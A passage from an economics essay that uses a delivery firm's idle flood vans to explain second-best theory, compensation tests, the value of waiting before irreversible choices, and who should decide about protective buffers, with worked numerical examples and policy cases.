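| 50 (best) | 1,250 | 1,500 | −1,500 | 1,250 |
| 80 (competition) | 3,200 | 0 | −2,400 | 800 |

People downstream are safer because the monopolist holds back 40 tonnes of output, though this looks wasteful because buyers would pay more for that output than it costs to make. If the monopoly is broken up, buyers gain 2,400, the owners lose 1,600 and the people downstream lose 1,200, so welfare falls by 400.

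Charging for the pollution while leaving the monopoly in place also reduces welfare. If the government charges the monopolist 30 a tonne for the damage, output falls to 25 and welfare to 937.5. The same charge on competing producers brings output to 50. O'Reilly's *Market Structure and Externalities* states the general rule that a charge equal to the damage gives the best result in a competitive market but not in others. Here, either reform does harm by itself, but the two together give the best outcome.

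If each tonne does damage d, breaking up the monopoly changes welfare by 800 − 40d, which is a gain when d is below 20. An analyst has to measure d, because it can't be inferred from the monopoly's inefficiency.

In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) answers several economists who tried to defend a simpler rule. Ng argued that damage grows faster the further policy moves from the textbook ideal, so a government that can't tell which way to move would risk losing more than it could gain and should stick to the textbook rule. Lipsey replied with an example in which this holds for low tariffs but reverses for high ones. Harberger thought a small reform would affect few markets with other serious distortions, but Lipsey put the share of economic activity affected by distortions at close to 100 percent.

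A more sceptical article, *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, accepts the theory for blackboard demonstrations but not for public decisions. This criticism has some force, since nobody at the depot could draw the demand curve for flood deliveries, but Lipsey doesn't ask anyone to. He recommends narrow questions, evidence and a good deal of judgement, and he would presume against departures from a competitive market unless someone gives good reasons for them. By that standard, the manager can start by presuming that idle vans are waste, but the medicine runs are a good enough reason to reconsider.

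### The case for removal

Accidental protection is usually poorly targeted. The vans help whichever villages are near the depot and whichever patients the drivers know. A village farther upstream may flood more often and get no help.

The savings could also pay for something better. Suppose the flood deliveries are worth £8,000 a year to the villages. For £5,000, the village surgery could keep an emergency stock of insulin and pay a boat owner to be on call, which would protect patients equally well.

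| Choice | Firm's yearly gain | Villages' yearly gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vans | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Sell them and replace nothing | £12,000 | −£8,000 | £4,000 |
| Sell them and pay for the replacement | £7,000 | £0 | £7,000 |

A shop makes the same kind of replacement when it deliberately gives food away instead of leaving it unsold. Keeping the vans is the worst choice overall, and the fact that they protect somebody isn't enough to justify spending £12,000 on a £5,000 job.

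Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, sets out a general version of this argument, which the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell developed for laws that try to shift income from rich to poor. Suppose courts made rich people pay double for the injuries they cause and poor people pay half. The rich would take too much care and the poor too little. The argument against such a rule has three steps:

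1. Replace it with an efficient rule, under which everyone pays for exactly the harm they cause.
2. Adjust taxes and benefits so that people at each income level are as well off as before.
3. Spend the resources this frees on making at least one person better off.

Critics object that governments often skip the second step. Weisbach replies that American taxes and benefits have become markedly more progressive over several decades, which he considers strong evidence, though not proof, that governments do adjust them. He adds that allowing laws to favour the poor also allows them to favour the rich. When parties alternate in power, their transfers could cancel out while the costs add up.

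This argument works well for income but less well for the depot, because the second step compensates people by income level. Two villagers who each earn £20,000 a year would get the same tax cut, even if only one needs insulin. When a buffer protects people from a particular danger, its replacement needs to reach the people in that danger.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Of the three choices, selling the vans and replacing nothing benefits the firm most. It also passes the test economists most often apply to such changes.

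The test dates from 1939, when economists were arguing over whether Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which had hurt landlords, had made the country as a whole better off. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Nicholas Kaldor answered that a change is an improvement if the gainers could more than compensate the losers. John Hicks took up the idea the same year, and economists call it the *Kaldor–Hicks test*. The firm could pay the villages £8,000 and still be £4,000 better off, so the sale passes even if the firm pays nothing.

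In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), Hicks admitted that reformers had usually not compensated the people who lost from their reforms, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think compensation was always due, but he wanted economists to consider every reform together with some measure to make up for the losses.

The economist Amartya Sen rejects the test altogether. If the gainers compensate the losers, nobody is worse off and the test is unnecessary. If they don't, Sen sees no reason to tell the losers that society has improved. This objection seems decisive in the villagers' case. The manager can still make modest use of the test, because a sale that fails it can't be worth making even with full compensation.

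Actually compensating the losers also costs more than the amount they receive. Equitable Growth's *Efficiency, inequality, and the costs of redistribution* describes the economist Nathaniel Hendren's point that the test leaves out the economic cost of moving money from one group to another. If the council taxed the firm to pay the villages, and each pound raised did 50p of damage elsewhere, compensating them would cost £12,000, as much as the sale saves.

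Compensation can stop while people are still losing their jobs, as happened in the United States. The country's Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which helps workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, dates from 1962 and has served more than 5 million people since 1974, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). A termination clause took effect on 1 July 2022, and the department stopped accepting new petitions, so workers newly displaced by imports could no longer apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) is a bill to revive the programme.

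Liscow (2022), in *Redistribution For Realists*, offers a reason why such promises fail. Many Americans regard their income as their own and resist redistribution through taxes, but support help with food, housing or transport. Liscow estimates that the American tax code is only about one-ninth as redistributive as it would need to be to do all the redistribution itself. Liscow and Weisbach disagree about how far taxes adjust, and neither studied the loss of a local buffer. But if Liscow is right about public attitudes, a stock of insulin is more likely to last than a cash payment to the villages.

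### Budget lines and unnoticed buffers

A deliberate replacement is easier to cut than accidental protection because its cost appears in a budget. In 2006 California bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million, to use in a pandemic or after an earthquake. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reports that the hospitals were not needed for any disaster in the next few years, and that Governor Jerry Brown then cut the $1.7 million that kept them ready, to help reduce the state's deficit.

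*Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) warned that without maintenance the hospitals would be "as good as useless in a disaster". By March 2020, as Covid spread, two were in storage and the state had divided the third among local agencies (*Officials long warned funding cuts would leave California vulnerable to pandemic*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). Officials had not yet decided whether to use what was left. Working units might not have saved many lives, because they would also have needed doctors and nurses. But the case shows how easily a government can cut a buffer in a year when nothing goes wrong.

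California now requires hospitals to keep their own three-month supply of masks, gowns and other protective equipment, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye*. Because hospitals pay for these supplies, the state's next deficit gives it no direct reason to drop the rule, though hospitals may lobby against it.

The depot's vans lasted for years because nobody had put a price on flood cover. The manager would do better to set up the replacement before selling any vans, with several years of funding that the firm can't withdraw on its own, and to keep one van until the boat has worked in a real flood. This is better than saying nothing and leaving the vans where they are, because the routing program has already identified them and secrecy would deny the people who pay for them any say.

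### When to wait

A firm that regrets selling a van can buy another in a few weeks, but some buffers are much harder to restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, waiting has a value of its own if better information is coming. Economists call this *quasi-option value*.

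Suppose the firm owns a raised yard, the only ground beside the river that stays dry in a flood, and a developer wants to build houses on it. The sale would bring benefits of £100,000. There is a 40 percent chance that the yard is vital for launching rescue boats and worth £200,000 to the villages, and a 60 percent chance that it is worth only £20,000 to them. In a year, the council will finish a survey that will establish which value is correct.

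The expected loss to the villages is 0.4 × £200,000 + 0.6 × £20,000, or £92,000. Selling now is therefore better by £8,000 on a simple comparison of averages.

Suppose the firm waits, and a year's delay costs £10,000 if the sale goes ahead. If the survey shows that the yard is vital, the firm keeps it and nobody gains or loses. If not, the sale yields £100,000 − £20,000 − £10,000, or £70,000. The expected gain from waiting is 0.6 × £70,000, or £42,000. Waiting is worth £34,000 more than selling now and remains the better choice unless the delay costs more than about £67,000.

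Irreversibility accounts for most of that difference. If the firm could undo a mistaken sale at a total cost of £20,000, selling now would be worth 0.6 × £80,000 − 0.4 × £20,000, or £40,000, and waiting would add only £2,000.

The firm itself has no reason to wait. It would give up £10,000 or more, while the benefit would go to the villages.

The case for waiting also depends on new information arriving. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever anyone decided. If the council has no survey under way, the firm will know no more next year than it does now. If people can learn only by making a change, a small, reversible cut to the buffer is more useful than a delay.

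Delay can also prolong harm. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of climate policy. Governments that wait for better science may avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too. Boston's school district similarly harmed teenagers when it dropped its new school hours.

In 2011 Bonnie Lowenthal, a member of the state assembly, asked legislators to keep the mobile hospitals ready for at least another year while they weighed the costs and benefits, according to California Healthline's *Assembly Member*. That year would have cost $1.7 million, less than a tenth of the purchase price, but making the same choice every year until 2020 would have cost about $15 million. A decision to wait should therefore include a question to answer and a deadline for answering it.

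There is little evidence on how much waiting is usually worth. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more first was worth over 75 percent of the average amount people would pay. For most buffers, the manager will probably gain more from finding out who depends on them than from calculating the value of waiting precisely.

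### Who should decide

The firm owns the vans, and the villagers have no vote in its decisions. Left to itself, the firm will choose whatever saves the most money, so the question is who else should have a say.

Supporters of regulation would give the decision to a public body, such as the council, which could set a floor or a charge. The villagers then wouldn't have to organize or pay for their own protection, but the council would need to know a lot. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* considers plantations that pollute water used by fishermen, where the best policy cuts banana output from 80,000 tons to 38,000. A cap could achieve this, but if the plantations differ in size, the government may struggle to set and enforce the right quota for each.

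Others, following the economist Ronald Coase, would let the two sides bargain. Suppose no cheap replacement exists and flood deliveries are worth £15,000 a year to the villages. Keeping the vans costs the firm £12,000, so both sides would be better off if the villages paid the firm any sum between those two figures to keep them. If the villages had a legal right to flood cover instead, the firm would have to offer them at least £15,000 to give it up, so it would keep the vans. The vans stay in either case, and the law affects only who pays for them.

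The obstacle is the cost of reaching a deal. In the forum post *Fake Explanations in Modern Science*, Abe gains $5 from a factory that costs his neighbour Barry $10. Ending the pollution would give them $5 to share, but if negotiating costs them $6, the pollution continues. At the depot, £3,000 is at stake, and getting a few hundred households to agree could easily cost more. The post calls such an outcome efficient, because no available deal would improve on it, but stresses that an efficient outcome isn't necessarily a good one.

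The villagers also can't bargain over vans they don't know about, and what they can offer depends on their income. Sen similarly objects to valuing things by what people would pay, which gives a pound the same weight whether it comes from a rich person or a poor one. Bargaining works best between a few parties who know what is at stake, such as the firm and a care home that borrows its diesel. Ruffin, in *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*, argues that we can't choose a remedy from theory alone, without looking closely at the institutions involved.

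A third position is that the people affected should take part in the decision, perhaps through a parish council or a patients' group. Sen, writing about environmental surveys, argues that people can judge a proposal only if they know the real alternatives and what everyone else will do. It would be better to ask a villager to choose between keeping the flood vans, with slightly more expensive parcels, and having an insulin stock with a boat on call. Asking her what a flood van is worth to her reveals little.

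Representation needs to come with some power over the decision. Louisville's parents commented on the new bus timetable but lacked that power. Boston's parents had more success, but the people with the most to lose are not always the best organized.

For the depot, a combination looks best. The council could require that medicine reach the villages in a flood and let the firm find the cheapest way, while the surgery and the villagers could reject a replacement they don't trust. This would use both the firm's knowledge of van costs and the villagers' knowledge of what happens when the road floods.

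Some of the people a buffer protects can't take part in decisions about it. For example, next month's crash victims can't attend a meeting about hospital beds, but the ambulance service could represent them, since it already records how long callers wait.
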